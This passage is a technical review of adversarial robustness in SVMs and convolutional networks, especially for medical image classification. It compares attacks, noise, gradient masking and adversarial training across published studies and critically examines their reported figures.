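Suppose a model has two features with weights w = (0.8, 0.6), and a patient has f(x) = 0.7. Since ‖w‖₂ is 1 and ‖w‖₁ is 1.4, the patient's distance to the boundary is 0.7 in the L2 norm and 0.5 in the L-infinity norm. To reach the boundary, an L2 attacker lowers the features by 0.56 and 0.42, and an L-infinity attacker lowers both by 0.5.

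If each feature has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the score has a standard deviation of 0.5 × ‖w‖₂ = 0.5. The prediction changes only if the score falls by at least 0.7, or 1.4 standard deviations, which happens in about 8% of draws. The noise vector has a length of at least 0.7 in about 38% of draws, but in most of those it doesn't lower the score enough to change the prediction.

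If a boundary can separate the classes, SVM training maximizes the L2 change that an attacker needs for the training patients nearest the boundary. Training fixes the scale of w so that the nearest patients on each side have scores of 1 and −1. By the formula above, their L2 distance to the boundary is then 1/‖w‖₂, so the smallest ‖w‖₂ gives the widest margin. This does not necessarily maximize the L-infinity change that an attacker needs. For example, the weights (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) give the same margin, but an L-infinity attacker needs about 30% less change with the second pair.

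A larger C, the penalty on training errors, usually narrows the margin. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, measured the effect on MNIST digits with pixels from 0 to 1. With C = 1,000, a linear SVM had a clean accuracy of 89.0%, and a successful attack changed the pixels by a total of 28.5 on average, or about nine brightness levels per pixel. With C = 20,000, clean accuracy rose to 91.4%, but the attacker needed about a third less change, a total of 18.7. The attack fooled both models on every image.

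A linear SVM's robust accuracy is the share of patients it classifies correctly with |f(x)| greater than ε‖w‖₁, so it can be calculated without running an attack. SVMs are usually trained with the hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)) for a case with label y = ±1. An L-infinity attacker can raise a linear SVM's loss to at most max(0, 1 − y·f(x) + ε‖w‖₁). Adversarial training of a linear SVM can therefore use the exact worst-case loss, whereas a CNN needs an attack such as PGD to approximate it.

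### What the Gaussian kernel changes

An SVM with a Gaussian kernel computes

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

The sum runs over the support vectors xᵢ, with labels yᵢ of +1 for disease and −1 for health, and weights αᵢ between 0 and C. Each support vector adds a bump to the score, centred on itself and pointing up or down according to its label. The gradient is

∇f(x) = Σᵢ 2γ αᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ − x) exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

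Each diseased support vector contributes a term to the gradient of the score that points towards that support vector, and each healthy one contributes a term that points away from it. The term is largest at a distance of 1/√(2γ) from the support vector and shrinks very quickly beyond that. Far from all the training data, the support vectors add almost nothing to the score, so it is close to b and the model gives the same answer for every record. An attacker who wants that answer and can make large changes to a record may only need to move it far from the training data.

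For a linear SVM, noise with a mean of zero leaves the average score unchanged. With a Gaussian kernel, noise of standard deviation σ in each of d features widens the bump around each support vector, on average, and multiplies its height by (1 + 2γσ²)^(−d/2). For a standardized record with 30 fields and γ = 1/30, a common default, noise of 0.1 standard deviations lowers the bumps by 1%, and noise of 0.5 lowers them by 22%. With γ = 1, noise of only 0.1 lowers them by 26%. As the bumps get lower, the constant b makes up more of the score, so noise tends to push borderline patients towards the class given by the sign of b.

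### A limit on how far the score can move

The linear argument carries over to kernels. Every kernel k corresponds to a mapping φ into a space where k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′). The SVM is linear in that space, with weight vector W = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ φ(xᵢ). A change δ to the input can therefore move the score by at most ‖W‖ times the kernel distance, which is the distance between φ(x) and φ(x + δ). Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, gives the general form of this bound and calls it folklore.

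The square of the kernel distance is k(x, x) − 2k(x, x + δ) + k(x + δ, x + δ). The Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical inputs, so

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖W‖ √(2 − 2 exp(−γ‖δ‖²)) ≤ ‖W‖ √(2γ) ‖δ‖

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of the change. The developer can calculate ‖W‖ after training from the support vectors, since ‖W‖² = Σᵢⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). If a patient's |f(x)| is larger than the middle expression for a given budget, no attack within that budget can flip the prediction. This is a certificate, like the ones for forests. It suits L2 budgets best, because an L-infinity budget of ε allows an L2 change of up to ε√d.

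A larger γ allows a less smooth model. In the last expression, quadrupling γ while keeping ‖W‖ fixed doubles the steepest slope the score can have. But retraining with a new γ also changes ‖W‖, so the bound alone doesn't identify the safest kernel.

A model with one standardized field and two support vectors shows how tight the bound is. The diseased support vector is at 1 and the healthy one at −1, each with α = 1, and b is 0. By symmetry, the boundary is at 0 for every γ, so the value for a patient at 1.1 has to change by 1.1 to reach it. The bound guarantees that no change below 0.72 flips the prediction when γ = 0.5, but guarantees only 0.17 when γ = 8. It is valid in both cases but far too low for the narrower kernel, γ = 8.

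### When the gradient points the wrong way

The same patient shows how a Gaussian SVM can mask its weakness. With γ = 0.5, the gradient at the patient's value of 1.1 is about +0.13, so an attacker who wants a lower score reduces that value and reaches the boundary at 0.

With γ = 8, the healthy support vector is so far away that it contributes only about 10⁻¹⁴ to the gradient. The diseased one lies just below the patient and makes the gradient about −1.5, so the attacker now raises the value. The score falls towards zero as the patient moves away from the diseased support vector, but it never becomes negative, because the boundary is in the other direction. FGSM would fail at every budget, and the model would look perfectly robust. PGD from a random starting point might succeed, because any start between 0 and 1 leads down to the boundary. In an image with hundreds of pixels, a random start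 is less likely to work.

Han and Rubinstein found this failure in a two-feature example and then measured it on MNIST. They trained Gaussian SVMs to separate 1s from 2s and used a 30-step gradient attack to try to turn 1s into 2s. The attack succeeded on every image at γ = 0.05, on 90% at γ = 0.1, on 36% at γ = 0.125 and on 1.5% at γ = 0.5. Clean accuracy stayed between 98.6% and 99.8% throughout. They concluded that a carefully chosen, less smooth kernel makes an SVM much more robust to this attack with little or no loss of accuracy.

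They also found that a developer can check for a warning sign without running an attack, by measuring the share of support vectors that have a support vector of the other class within a distance of 2/√γ. This share fell from 100% at γ = 0.05 to 0.1% at γ = 0.5, roughly in step with the attack's success. It seems to measure whether the gradient leads across the gap between the classes, not how wide the gap is.

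Their own second attack suggests that much of the apparent robustness was masking. An SVM for all ten digits computes one score per digit and picks the highest. The ordinary attack lowers the highest score but may also lower the runner-up's. The new attack follows the gradient of the ratio between the two, so that the top score falls relative to the runner-up. Against SVMs with γ = 0.5, it raised the success rate from about 24% to 100%. One of these Gaussian SVMs was more accurate than a linear SVM trained on the same images, but it was no harder to fool. The average total change was 17.8 for the Gaussian SVM and 19.3 for the linear one.

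On USPS, another set of digits, the ratio attack was less effective, raising the success rate from 38% to 71%. The attack cannot work with only two classes, because one score is then the negative of the other and their ratio is constant. The results for pairs of digits have therefore not been tested with a better attack.

An attacker doesn't need the hospital's own SVM to craft inputs that fool it. Han and Rubinstein split the MNIST training set into five parts and trained a Gaussian SVM on each. Images altered to fool one SVM also fooled another in 65% to 72% of cases.

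### Why earlier studies disagreed

The most favourable early result is open to the same question about attack strength. In *Vulnerability of machine learning models to adversarial examples*, Vidnerová and Neruda (2016) attacked several models with a genetic algorithm that needs only a model's outputs. It starts with 50 images, changes them randomly, and keeps those that look most like the original digit and bring the model's output closest to "zero". After 10,000 generations, it had fooled a CNN in all nine runs and a Gaussian SVM in none. They attribute the difference to the local bumps of the SVM's kernel.

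But the genetic search never fooled a linear SVM either. A linear boundary always has a nearest point, and Han and Rubinstein's gradient attack crossed the boundary for every image. The genetic search must therefore have missed changes that would fool the linear SVM, and it may have missed some for the Gaussian SVM too. In four runs, an image made to fool an SVM with a polynomial kernel also fooled the Gaussian one. These images were noisy, but a person would still have read them correctly. The search also penalized large changes, so its failure against the Gaussian SVM is some evidence that this model needed larger changes than the CNN, but poor evidence that it was safe.

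Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, came to the opposite conclusion, that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". His theoretical work suggests that clean and robust accuracy are more likely than not to conflict. On this view, choosing the kernel width for clean accuracy would not be enough to make a classifier robust, and a developer would have to choose a suitable family of models or train for robust accuracy directly.

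### A larger comparison with neural networks

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) revisited the dispute with more models and stronger attacks. They tested kernel machines, which all compute a weighted sum of kernel values but minimize different losses. An SVM uses the hinge loss, kernel ridge regression the squared error, and kernel logistic regression the logistic loss. Two further variants were random feature classifiers, which approximate a kernel to save computing time, and recursive feature machines, which learn how much weight to give each direction in the input.

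The experiments used both the Gaussian kernel and the Laplacian kernel, which has a sharp peak because it falls off with the distance between two inputs instead of the squared distance. The comparison models were a fully connected network, a small CNN called LeNet-5 and a much larger one, WideResNet-28-10. The main datasets were FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits), with smaller tests on house numbers and colour photographs. The experiments did not include clinical data or random forests.

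For each type of model, the researchers kept the settings with the best clean accuracy on validation data. They then ran AutoAttack and 100-step PGD, and reported the lower of the two robust accuracies. AutoAttack normally combines several attacks, but they ran only one, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The L-infinity budgets went up to 55 on the 0-to-255 scale. The table gives accuracy in percent under PGD.

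| | Clothing, no attack | Budget 8 | Budget 20 | Japanese characters, no attack | Budget 8 | Budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
| LeNet-5 | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |

On clothing, both SVMs are far ahead of both CNNs, and the Laplacian SVM leads LeNet by 42 points at a budget of 8. On the Japanese characters, both CNNs beat both SVMs at that budget. The Laplacian SVM overtakes LeNet only at larger budgets, and the Gaussian SVM trails it at every budget up to 40.

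Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are natively more robust than neural networks, by up to 40 percentage points with many classes and 70 with two. The 70-point gap is between Gaussian kernel logistic regression and a fully connected network, not an SVM and a CNN, and was measured on one pair of clothing classes at a budget of 20. In the most striking ten-class result, on the Japanese characters at a budget of 40, kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet. The paper reports the Gaussian SVM's accuracy at the same budget inconsistently, as 16.2% in the text and 3.9% in the detailed results.

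The disagreement with Wang is partly about the standard of comparison. At a budget of 20, the Gaussian SVM's accuracy on clothing falls from 89.6% to 8.3%. That is not robust by any ordinary standard, but it is better than LeNet's 0.2%.

The advantage also shrinks on harder images. Kernel machines beat the fully connected network on four of five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, by at most about 4 points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines under L2 attacks and more robust under L-infinity attacks. These tests, and those on house numbers, used ridge regression and recursive feature machines, so they don't show how an SVM would do on photographs, let alone on medical images.

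### Whether the attacks were strong enough

To check for gradient masking, Yadav and colleagues also ran a black-box attack called SPSA. It moves all pixels up or down at random by a tiny amount, records how the loss changes, and averages 16 or 32 trials to estimate the gradient. If a model's gradients are useless, SPSA may do more damage than PGD. At a budget of 8, a Laplacian random feature classifier was 84.6% accurate on the Japanese characters under PGD but 30.1% accurate under SPSA.

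The SVMs passed this check. On clothing at a budget of 12, the Gaussian SVM kept 68.3% accuracy under SPSA and only 32.5% under PGD. But SPSA's trial steps are at most 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale, so it estimates the same local slope that PGD calculates. In the two-support-vector example with γ = 8, both attacks would start in the wrong direction. ZOO failed against boosted trees for a related reason. A search that starts from a misclassified image, or Han and Rubinstein's ratio attack, would have been a more independent test.

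The PGD results are evidence against severe gradient masking. At the largest budget, 55, PGD reduced both SVMs to below 1% on both data sets, which would be very unlikely if the gradients were useless. The SVM figures at smaller budgets are still upper limits, and the 73.4% for kernel logistic regression needs testing with a stronger attack before anyone relies on it.

Narrower Laplacian kernels generally had higher robust accuracy but often lower clean accuracy. Less smooth kernels were also more robust on three of four data sets. The added robustness could be real, since a narrow kernel keeps distant patients from influencing the score. But masking would also produce this pattern, because gradient attacks get stuck more easily on narrow kernels.

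The researchers acknowledge that attacks tuned for neural networks may make kernel machines look more robust than they are, though they think this unlikely because the loss should be smooth. They also note that the image attacks used only norm-based budgets, the data sets were simple, there is no proof that kernel machines are more robust, and the masking in random feature classifiers remains partly unexplained. Besides measuring averages, they searched for the smallest change that fooled each model on each of 388 clothing images that every model had classified correctly. For the median image, fooling kernel logistic regression took a larger change than fooling either adversarially trained network.

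They also developed a form of adversarial training for kernel machines. Near a training case, an L-infinity attacker can move the score by about ε‖∇f(x)‖₁, which is the linear formula with the gradient in place of the weights. The method adds this amount to the loss as a penalty. It needs a loss with a smooth second derivative, which rules out the SVM's hinge loss, so they applied it to Gaussian kernel logistic regression. The method improved robustness, but training on ten classes took about 24 hours instead of 30 seconds.

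### Records in tables

The part of the 2026 study relevant to patient records is an appendix on three data sets: phishing websites, a bank's marketing calls, and adult incomes from a census. Yadav and colleagues ran an attack called CaFA on kernel ridge regression, a recursive feature machine and a fully connected network, but not on an SVM or a CNN. CaFA changes each field according to its type, then checks the record against rules learned from the data and repairs the record if it breaks any of them. The table gives accuracy in percent before the attack and after the repair step, for the smallest and largest L-infinity budgets.

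| Data set | Budget | Network | Kernel ridge regression | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | None | 94.8 | 92.6 | 95.2 |
| | 0.01 | 42.0 | 31.1 | 63.5 |
| | 0.075 | 31.5 | 32.2 | 41.8 |
| Bank marketing | None | 87.8 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| | 0.01 | 84.3 | 85.7 | 75.0 |
| | 0.075 | 64.6 | 85.9 | 70.8 |
| Adult income | None | 84.3 | 72.4 | 80.8 |
| | 0.01 | 64.2 | 51.2 | 38.0 |
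| | 0.075 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 30.4 |

The researchers interpret this as an advantage for kernel machines on the phishing and bank data, but it depends on the kernel machine. The recursive feature machine beats the network at every budget only on phishing, and ridge regression does so only on bank marketing. On adult income, the network is well ahead of both.

Even these differences are uncertain, because the accuracies cover only the records that satisfied the rules after each stage, and those records may differ between models and budgets. On phishing data, ridge regression's accuracy rises from 31.1% to 36.8% when the attack budget grows from 0.01 to 0.03. If the attack found every possible error, a larger budget couldn't raise accuracy on the same records, so either the set of records changed or the attack missed some errors.

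Han and Rubinstein tested an SVM on tabular data describing emails by 57 features, each scaled from 0 to 1. As γ rose from 0.2 to 100, the success rate of their gradient attack in passing spam off as legitimate mail fell from 42% to 13%, while clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 93%. They could not run the ratio attack on this model because it had only two classes, so the fall may reflect the attack losing its gradients as much as the boundary being farther away.

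## How a convolutional network responds to noise and attack

A CNN's score changes gradually as the pixels change, much as an SVM's does, so an attacker can follow its gradient. But because the score depends on several layers of filters, no short formula gives the smallest change that flips a prediction. Most of the evidence about medical CNNs therefore comes from attacking trained networks and counting the errors.

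### From pixels to a diagnosis

A filter with three weights, (−1, 2, −1), illustrates the first step. The network slides it along a row of pixels, and at each position multiplies the three pixels by the matching weights and adds the results. On an even patch with brightness values (10, 10, 10), the response is −10 + 20 − 10 = 0. On a thin bright line, (10, 20, 10), it is −10 + 40 − 10 = 20, so the filter responds to thin bright lines.

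The network then applies a nonlinearity to each response, usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative responses with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinearity, any number of filter layers would compute no more than a single linear score. Pooling then shrinks the map of responses, often by keeping only the largest in each small neighbourhood, so a line that shifts by a pixel still produces much the same result.

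In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) used a five-layer network. Its first layer slides 32 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, across an image of 224 by 224 pixels. After the ReLU, pooling roughly halves the width and height of the response maps. Four more layers repeat these steps, doubling the number of filters each time to reach 512 in the last layer. Each filter in these layers combines the responses of all the filters in the previous layer. By the last layer, each response depends on most of the image. The softmax function then converts the scores for the diagnoses into probabilities that add up to 1.

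### One filter under noise and under attack

If each pixel under the three-weight filter has independent noise with a standard deviation of ε, the variance of the response is (1 + 4 + 1)ε² = 6ε², so the response typically moves by √6 ε, or about 2.4ε. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε can instead raise the response by ε + 2ε + ε = 4ε by adding the pattern (−ε, +ε, −ε), whose signs match those of the weights. On a single patch, the attack has less than twice the effect of the noise.

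The difference between the effects of attack and noise grows when the network combines patches. Suppose a later layer averages the responses from 100 patches, 300 pixels in all. The noise differs from patch to patch and mostly cancels, so the average moves by only about 0.24ε. The attacker repeats the same pattern in every patch, so the average rises by 4ε. The attack has about 16 times the effect of the noise, close to the maximum of √300, or about 17, for a linear score with 300 features.

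This example leaves out the ReLU, which can narrow the gap between noise and attack. On even patches the clean response is 0, so the ReLU removes the negative half of the noise, which would otherwise cancel the positive half. Noise then raises the average by about 0.98ε, compared with 4ε for the attack. On patches with a strong bright line, the response stays positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and the ratio is again 16. On patches with a strongly negative response, neither noise nor attack has any effect. A real network has many layers and patches of every kind, so only an experiment can measure the gap.

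Some natural changes don't cancel out. Patient movement might blur a row so that each pixel becomes the average of itself and its two neighbours. The three middle pixels of the line (10, 10, 20, 10, 10) then all become 13.3, and the filter's response falls from 20 to 0. Blur affects every patch in the same direction, so it resembles an attack more than detector grain.

### A crafted pattern against a random one

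*Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) directly compares crafted and random changes of the same size on medical images. The crafted changes are universal perturbations, single patterns that an attacker adds unchanged to every image. The algorithm that computes them starts with a blank pattern and goes through the training images in random order. For each image, it uses FGSM to find a change that would fool the network, adds this change to the pattern, and keeps the total within a fixed norm.

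In one experiment, researchers added a crafted pattern to chest X-rays to make Inception V3, a widely used CNN, label every image as pneumonia. The pattern's L2 norm was at most 2% of an average image's, which is about 2.7 brightness levels per pixel for a 299 by 299 image on the 0-to-255 scale. The network labelled 93.3% of the test images as pneumonia with the crafted pattern, compared with 47.2% with a random pattern of the same size.

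The success rate counts every image that the network puts in the target class, pneumonia, including those that belong there. Half of the 540 test images showed pneumonia and the network was 97.6% accurate, so a pattern that did nothing would score about 50%. The 47.2% for random noise therefore does not mean that the noise fooled the network almost half the time. Relative to this random control, the crafted pattern moved roughly 87% of the images that the network would otherwise have called normal into the pneumonia class.

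The fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes, doesn't have this baseline. The table shows this rate for Inception V3 under the L2 norm, for attacks meant to cause any change of label. The sizes in brightness levels are averages per pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale.

| | Skin lesions | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size relative to an average image | 4% | 6% | 4% |
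| Approximate size in brightness levels | 6.6 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Labels changed by the crafted pattern | 92.2% | 70.2% | 81.7% |
| Labels changed by a random pattern | 14.1% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Random noise of this size was nearly harmless on the retinal scans and X-rays, but it changed one label in seven on the skin images. The effect also depended on the network. Random noise changed only 4.9% of the labels that VGG16, an older and simpler design, gave to the same skin images.

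Hirano and colleagues tested seven architectures, and the crafted patterns worked on all of them, although a pattern made for one often failed on another. On chest X-rays, the fooling rates for VGG16 and the larger VGG19 were only about 50%. That is lower than 81.7% but not very reassuring, because under the L2 attack VGG16 classified most X-rays as pneumonia and VGG19 classified most as normal. A network that gives every patient the same diagnosis is useless, even though it is right about half the time on a balanced test set.

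### How far attacks reduce performance

An attacker who computes a separate change for each image needs even less. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained a 50-layer ResNet to distinguish three subtypes of kidney cancer on microscope slides. ResNets are CNNs with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The researchers cut each slide into tiles, picked 100 at random and averaged the predictions. The AUC on 249 patients from Aachen was 0.960, and PGD at three strengths reduced it to 0.919, 0.749 and 0.429.

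The three strengths were ε = 0.00025, 0.00075 and 0.0015, but the article's main text doesn't specify the norm or the pixel scale. If these are L-infinity budgets on a 0-to-1 scale, as is common with PGD, the strongest attack changed no pixel by more than 0.4 of a brightness level. A doctor who didn't know which tiles the researchers had altered began to notice the changes at about ε = 0.19, more than 100 times the strongest attack. That threshold comes from one observer and three tiles, but the margin is wide enough that a few more observers would hardly change the conclusion.

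An AUC of 0.429 is worse than guessing. Noise heavy enough to hide the tissue would bring the AUC towards 0.5, but an attack can reverse the ranking of patients. On a second task, distinguishing two subtypes of stomach cancer, the AUC fell from 0.782 to 0.380, 0.029 and then 0.000, where the network ranked every pair of patients with different subtypes in the wrong order. Averaging over 100 tiles gave no protection because, as in the filter example, the attacker pushed all the tiles in the same direction.

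In *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) trained VGG16 networks to recognize cancer in lung nodules on CT, breast lesions on mammograms and brain lesions on MRI. They used L-infinity budgets and ran PGD for ten steps. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Lung CT | Mammography | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.41 | 76.43 | 93.64 |
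| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 41.84 | 45.36 | 61.36 |
| PGD, ε = 0.002 | 26.92 | 27.68 | 24.32 |
| PGD, ε = 0.004 | 25.64 | 23.93 | 6.36 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.004 | 31.12 | 24.46 | 43.03 |

According to the description of the attacks, pixels run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.004 is about one brightness level out of 255. The paper also mentions scaling the pixels to unit variance. If the attack used that scale, the changes were even smaller.

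The network's 6.36% accuracy on MRI under attack equals its error rate on clean scans (100 − 93.64). The attack seems to have reversed every answer, so the network got right only the scans it had previously got wrong. If so, its robust accuracy, in the sense used here, is zero. Mammography shows the same pattern at ε = 0.006, where the accuracy of 23.57% again equals the clean error rate. Testing only with FGSM would have understated the network's vulnerability on MRI, because FGSM left 43% accuracy at a budget where PGD left 6%.

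At ε = 0.004, PGD lowered the accuracy of a similar network on CIFAR-10 photographs only from 86.13% to 71.90%. Joel and colleagues conclude that networks trained on medical images are more vulnerable than others. They may be right, but part of the difference could be due to resolution, since CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide. The tasks also differ in the number of classes and how the images vary.

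The file format matters when attack budgets are this small. An 8-bit image stores only whole brightness levels, so saving the file rounds away any change of less than half a level. An attack with ε = 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale, about a quarter of a level, would have to change the pixels after the program has loaded them. CT and MRI files usually store finer gradations, and in 8-bit images a budget of one full level largely avoids the problem.

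Joel and colleagues also used the attack to identify images the network was more likely to misclassify. When they removed the 20% of test images whose predictions were easiest to flip, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 81.3% for CT and from 93.6% to 98.8% for MRI. Images whose predictions flip after a tiny change lie close to the network's decision boundary, where it also makes many of its mistakes on unaltered images. The researchers suggest passing such images to a radiologist.

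### Depth and design

Networks with almost the same clean accuracy can differ greatly under attack. Rodriguez and colleagues compared their five-layer CNN with ResNets of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers, and trained each network ten times on different splits of the data. All had clean accuracies between 95% and 98%. The table gives accuracy in percent under a 20-step PGD attack with an L-infinity budget.

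| | Budget | Five-layer CNN | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1 | 88.4 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Skin lesions | 0.1 | 92.6 | 53.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 | 43.6 |
| Retinal scans | 2 | 78.4 | 55.9 | 35.2 | 38.0 | 36.1 |

The paper doesn't state the unit of these budgets. It is probably one brightness level out of 255, since its training budgets are 3/255, 1/255 and 10/255.

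The five-layer network's lead on chest X-rays is very large, and Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that medical teams without the means to defend a network choose the smallest one that performs adequately. This advice goes somewhat beyond the evidence. For each data set, they reported the budget at which the most and least robust networks were furthest apart, so the table shows the five-layer network at its best. Its advantage may also come from something other than size. Although it has few layers, it is not a small network, since its wide filters contain about 8.5 million weights by the paper's description. Among the ResNets, the 8-layer version did best on all three data sets, but robustness did not decline steadily from 20 layers to 50.

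The attacks also targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. On the retinal scans, which have four classes, forcing that prediction is harder than causing an error of any kind, so the robust accuracies there may be too high.

The pathology experiments also leave it unclear whether a CNN's size affects its robustness. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested BiT, a CNN similar to their ResNet but with more parameters and more pretraining data. At the highest of the three attack strengths, PGD fooled BiT on 45.6% of tiles and the ResNet on 50.2%, while AutoAttack fooled BiT on 56.9% and the ResNet on 48.7%.

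CNNs differed more clearly from a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches rather than relying on sliding filters. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and repeatedly combines information from all the patches, using learned weights that depend on the image. On clean kidney slides, the transformer's AUC was 0.958, close to the ResNet's. Under the three PGD attacks it fell to 0.944, 0.908 and 0.827, whereas the ResNet's fell to 0.429. The transformer's gradients were smaller, and its internal representations kept the cancer subtypes further apart.

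At the three strengths, PGD fooled the ResNet between 3.5 and 6.5 times as often as the transformer, which doesn't support the article's description of the transformer as "orders of magnitude more robust". At a much larger budget, ε = 0.1, the attack succeeded 64.0% of the time on the ResNet and 60.9% on the transformer, so the transformer's advantage had nearly disappeared. A 64.0% success rate is surprisingly low for a white-box attack of that size on an undefended CNN. The accuracy of Rodriguez and colleagues' ResNet-50 on chest X-rays fell below 1% at a budget of probably one brightness level. The attacks on both pathology networks may therefore have been weaker than they could have been.

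### Recent tests with blur, noise and attacks

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that worst-case attacks may not represent ordinary clinical conditions well. They tested CNNs that sort colorectal tissue images into nine classes, and measured the probability that a prediction stays correct under random changes of a given kind. An 18-layer ResNet had an accuracy of 90.7% on unaltered images, but its probability of a correct answer fell to 77.0% with altered colour saturation, 66.0% with an out-of-focus image and 40.2% with motion blur. A 50-layer ResNet did hardly better under motion blur, at 40.7%.

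Motion blur can thus halve a CNN's accuracy without any attacker, probably because it removes the fine detail that many filters respond to, as in the filter example. Brightness changes also did considerable harm, and the smaller network scored between 63% and 77% under them. Adding the same amount to every pixel would not change the output of the filter (−1, 2, −1), because its weights add up to zero, but the weights of learned filters need not. Blur may do less harm on full-size slides. The study's images come from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical pictures whose standard version is only 28 pixels wide, so a blur of a few pixels covers a large part of the image. The study tested neither an attack nor simple random noise, so it can't show how the two compare.

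*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* by Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) makes that comparison, though for other kinds of network. They tested four small models on seven MedMNIST data sets, training each model on only 50 images per class. Three were transformers, including their own design, ZACH-ViT, which ignores the position of each image patch. The fourth, ABMIL, combines parts of an image using learned weights. The natural changes were Gaussian noise, blur, altered brightness and contrast, JPEG compression and the removal of part of the image. The attacks were FGSM and 10-step PGD with L-infinity budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

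On average, ZACH-ViT kept 92% of its clean performance under the natural changes, 23% under FGSM and 18% under PGD. ABMIL kept 96%, 31% and 30%, but its clean performance was lower on most of the data sets. Both models lost far more performance under attack than under noise, so the gap is not limited to CNNs, and replacing the filters with a transformer does not remove it.

This contradicts the pathology result less directly than it might seem to. The smallest attack here, one brightness level, is about 2.6 times the size of the largest in the main pathology experiment, if that experiment used a 0-to-1 scale. The pathology transformer was also much larger and had been pretrained on many other images. A pretrained transformer may well withstand extremely small attacks better than a ResNet does but still fail against slightly larger ones. Neither 2026 study compares a standard CNN with a transformer,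 so the 2022 pathology experiments remain the more direct evidence for that comparison.

### What adversarial training gains and costs

For adversarial training, Joel and colleagues used PGD to alter half of the images in each batch. They then attacked the retrained networks with PGD at an L-infinity budget of 0.002 on the 0-to-1 scale. Accuracy was 67.7% for CT, 63.4% for mammography and 87.2% for MRI, compared with 24% to 28% before adversarial training. All three figures remained below the original networks' accuracy on clean images. The benefit shrank at larger budgets, and training against too large a budget stopped the networks from learning.

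The kidney cancer network improved even more. Its AUC under the strongest of the three PGD attacks rose from 0.429 to 0.932, while its AUC on clean slides fell only from 0.960 to 0.954. For stomach cancer, the AUC under the strongest attack rose from 0.000 to 0.595, which is still of little clinical use, and the clean AUC fell from 0.782 to 0.754. For the vision transformer, the same training raised the kidney cancer AUC under the strongest attack from 0.827 to 0.906 but lowered it under the weakest from 0.944 to 0.932, so the training is worthwhile only if realistic attacks are strong.

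Training a network against one attack may not protect it from another. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also tested AdvDrop, which removes fine detail from an image instead of adding a pattern to it. At its strongest setting, AdvDrop fooled the ordinary ResNet on 55.8% of tiles and the adversarially trained one on 75.8%. Training against PGD had apparently made the network more dependent on features that AdvDrop can remove.

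Universal perturbations were harder to defend against. Hirano and colleagues retrained Inception V3 in five rounds, each time on a mixture of clean images and images with one of ten universal patterns. After each round, they attacked the retrained network with a new universal pattern computed against it. On retinal scans, the fooling rate under the L2 norm fell from 70.2% to 13.1%, but on skin lesions it fell only from 92.2% to 82.1%. On chest X-rays it fell from 81.7% to 46.7%, but the retrained network classified most of the attacked images as normal, so the lower rate does not show that the defense partly worked.

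Retraining worked better against attacks that aimed for one particular diagnosis. Their success rates on retinal scans and X-rays fell to about what they would be without an attack, and accuracy on clean images did not drop. Joel and colleagues suggest that the training method explains the difference between their results and the weaker ones, since some researchers train on single-step attacks and others on iterative ones like PGD. The type of attack probably matters too, because defending against a universal pattern is different from defending against a change computed for one image.

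Rodriguez and colleagues found a much larger loss of clean accuracy after adversarial training. Their ResNet-50 fell from 96.9% to 89.9% on chest X-rays and from 95.2% to 88.7% on retinal scans. ResNet-32 fell from 95.1% to 62.8% on the retinal scans, a loss that hospitals would be unlikely to accept for protection against a rare attack. The advantage of shallow networks was also less consistent. ResNet-8 was the most robust on X-rays and skin images, but on retinal scans it kept 47.3% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 4, compared with 68.0% for ResNet-50. The comparison did not include the five-layer network.

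Adversarial training also takes longer. Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch. The seven-step PGD that Rodriguez and colleagues used for the X-rays adds seven more, so training takes roughly eight times as long. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, a more recent comparison of five CNNs on skin images, Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025) say they trained each network only once because of this added time.

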